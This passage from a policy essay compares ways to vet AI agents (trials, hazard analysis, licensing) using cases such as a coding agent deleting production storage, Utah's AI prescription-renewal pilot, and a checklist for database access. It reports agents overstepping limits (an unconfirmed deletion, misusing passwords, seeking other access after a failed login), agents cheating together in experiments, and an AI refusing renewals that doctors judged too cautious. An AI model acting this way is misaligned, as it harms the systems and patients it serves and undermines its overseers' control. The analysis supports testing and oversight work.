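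Conformity tests then check whether the product meets its specification, including under stress. The Federal Aviation Administration requires tests of aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. Version control records which software is running and what changed. If a fault appears after release, a recall lets the maker correct every copy.

A hazard analysis would probably have identified the missing confirmation step at PocketOS, because analysts would have checked what could stop a deletion regardless of who ordered it. A trial could have missed it. If the agent had behaved well every time, it would never have sent the delete command, and nobody would have learned that Railway's system would run it without confirmation. A conformity test could have shown that Cursor's guardrails did not cover that command.

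But engineers can only analyse the hazards they think of. Crane did not know that his token could delete storage, so he probably would not have listed that hazard. Testing the agent in a realistic copy of his system might have revealed it. Trials are also better than analysis at revealing an agent's habits, such as searching for another way in after a failed login. But they need to reproduce the agent's working conditions, including any teammates, since the agents in Vaid's experiments rarely cheated alone.

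The main weakness of crew checks is that news of a person's failures may not reach the next employer. The master of the Happy Aras left "by mutual agreement", and his next employer may have learned nothing from that phrase. An AI agent's developer, however, can warn all its customers when it hears about a dangerous failure at one of them.

### When the model changes

A developer may replace the model inside an agent several times a year. If the new model is like a new crew member, the old model's good record counts for little and the deployer should repeat the trial. If it is like a replacement part, the deployer needs to check that it meets the old specification and works with the rest of the system.

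The second approach can miss new abilities. Suppose the old model never misused a certain password because it could not work out what the password was for. The specification might not test for that misuse, so a more capable model could meet every requirement and still be dangerous. The new model's trial should include tasks the old model could not do.

If deployers treat only a new model as a new crew member, they can miss faults introduced by other updates. In March 2026, an Anthropic update made Claude Code lose track of its reasoning, although the model had not changed. A deployer that tested only new models would not have tested this update. A deployer that did rerun its trials would still have missed the bug unless a trial included a session left idle for over an hour.

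Deployers can rerun hundreds of old tests overnight, so they can do this after any change to an agent. When the model itself is new, they can also add new trials and temporary restrictions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting even when the agent hasn't changed, because its surroundings may have.

### A licence for software

Medicine is trying both approaches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, as Bressman, Shachar and Stern note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). That system works best when one manufacturer makes a tool for one purpose, such as identifying high-risk lung lesions. It works less well when one company trains a general model, another adapts it for medicine and a third supplies plug-ins.

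Bressman and his co-authors would license such systems much as states license clinicians. A table from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the parallels. The software would pass the equivalent of national board exams, work under supervision in approved centres and receive a licence for defined functions and patients. Each hospital would then decide which of those functions to allow, monitor the results and switch the system off if they were poor. A licensing board could order a patch or revoke the licence, and would keep a public database of models that had been disciplined, which would help with the problem of uninformative references.

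Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026. Bergman described to Penn LDI how it might work in a rural clinic that had lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. After a supervised period, it might get a one- or two-year licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe alone.

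The exam is the least convincing part of this plan. A person who scores at the median can almost certainly also read a simple chart or count tablets in a photograph, so the exam need not test such things. Kelly and colleagues found that leading models can answer three versions of an easy question and fail the fourth. The supervised period and the checks in each hospital therefore matter more for software than for doctors. Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, for which the vendor's good results did not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. *The Farrandoc* requires much the same of shipowners.

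The annual re-examination in Bressman's plan may also be too infrequent. Yearly exams suit doctors because their knowledge changes slowly, but if a developer updates its system every month, a hospital could be using the eleventh version since the last exam.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. State and federal laws do not technically allow software to do this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

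Evidence from a different task persuaded the company's founders. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that, in a study of urgent-care video consultations, the system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five cases and chose a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Deciding whether a patient should stay on a heart drug is different because it may depend on a recent blood test.

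Utah required an on-the-job trial for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. The system cannot start new prescriptions, change treatments or renew controlled drugs. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for an immediate suspension, but the department refused because doctors were still reviewing every decision.

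According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is sent out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 250 decisions were correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 correct decisions, it could be as high as 0.24%, or 240 mistakes in 100,000 renewals.

Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals its AI system recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company prefers 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. But only renewals that the first doctor questioned went to a second, so the second opinion could only raise the score. By September the system had received 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600. Reviewers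 flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, with both doctors disagreeing with the AI. The company's figures are getting more scrutiny than Captain Mutlu's undisclosed reference did, because ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing them for the state.

The system declined to renew 28% of requests, and the doctors thought 31% of those refusals were too cautious. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the tuned system also approved exactly the requests the doctors thought it had been too cautious about, renewals would rise from 72% of requests to about 81%, and roughly one renewal in nine would be of a kind the tested version had refused. The earlier agreement rate would not cover those renewals, so a careful regulator would restart the count of 250 after such a change.

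Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who also doubt that the system can see patients' laboratory results. Its rules require it to refer difficult cases to a doctor, but it cannot act on a blood test it never receives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to health records, and compared the system's position with the information that clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. This comparison applies the crew standard, and it is fair if many doctors renew without looking at the record. Under the equipment standard, Utah would also ask whether connecting the record would prevent enough harm to justify the cost, regardless of what doctors usually do.

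Utah approved three more medical AI pilots in October that could eventually operate without human review, as Vaidya reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). The following month, the state published a draft bill that combines the two standards. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output could face a malpractice claim, as a health care provider would. Hospitals would also have to record which version of each tool they run, which patients it is for, who can overrule it and whom to tell when it fails.

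Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a clinician assesses each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Checking a sample does not count, and neither does approval by someone with too many outputs or too little time to judge them. The second and third phases of the Doctronic pilot would not meet this definition, so such a system could continue only under a special agreement with the state.

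Doctors disagree about whether human review will remain a good safeguard. The head of the American Medical Association told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop", while Emanuel and others argued in *JAMA* that keeping them there may lead to worse outcomes (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). A hospital can test whether review helps by comparing the errors its reviewers correct with the errors they introduce.

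### A coding agent and a live database

The checklist below is for a company about to give a coding agent access to its production database. "Crew" marks checks an employer would run on an engineer, and "equipment" marks checks a buyer would run on a machine. A small company that cannot do everything at once should start with the passwords and backups, because these also protect it from its own staff.

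| Check | What the company needs to see | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance | The developer's full test results on similar work, including the failures. A headline score or a list of well-known customers is not enough. | Crew: certificates and references |
| Trial in the job | In 300 runs on a copy of the company's own system, with failed logins and a decoy password, the agent never uses the password or deletes anything unasked. | Both: fitness for this post, and testing under stress |
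| Local knowledge | The agent's instructions identify the live volumes and explain what each password can do. | Crew: *The Clan Gordon* and *The Farrandoc* |
| Permissions | The agent can reach only the passwords its task requires, and none of them allows more than the task does. | Equipment: hazard analysis |
| Irreversible commands | Software outside the model blocks a test deletion until a named person approves it, and shows that person what the volume contains. | Equipment: conformity testing |
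| Recovery | Backups are stored separately, and staff have restored the database from them within a time the business can tolerate. | Both: a prudent owner expects mistakes and breakdowns |
| Supervision | Someone with enough time reads a random selection of the agent's logs and can stop it. | Crew: *The Marion* |
| Updates | The company knows which version is running, repeats the trial and the test deletion after every change, and can return to the previous version. | Both: a new crew member and a replaced part |
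| Records | Dated results show what the company tested, what failed and who approved the deployment. | Both: the owner of the Happy Aras could not prove its care |
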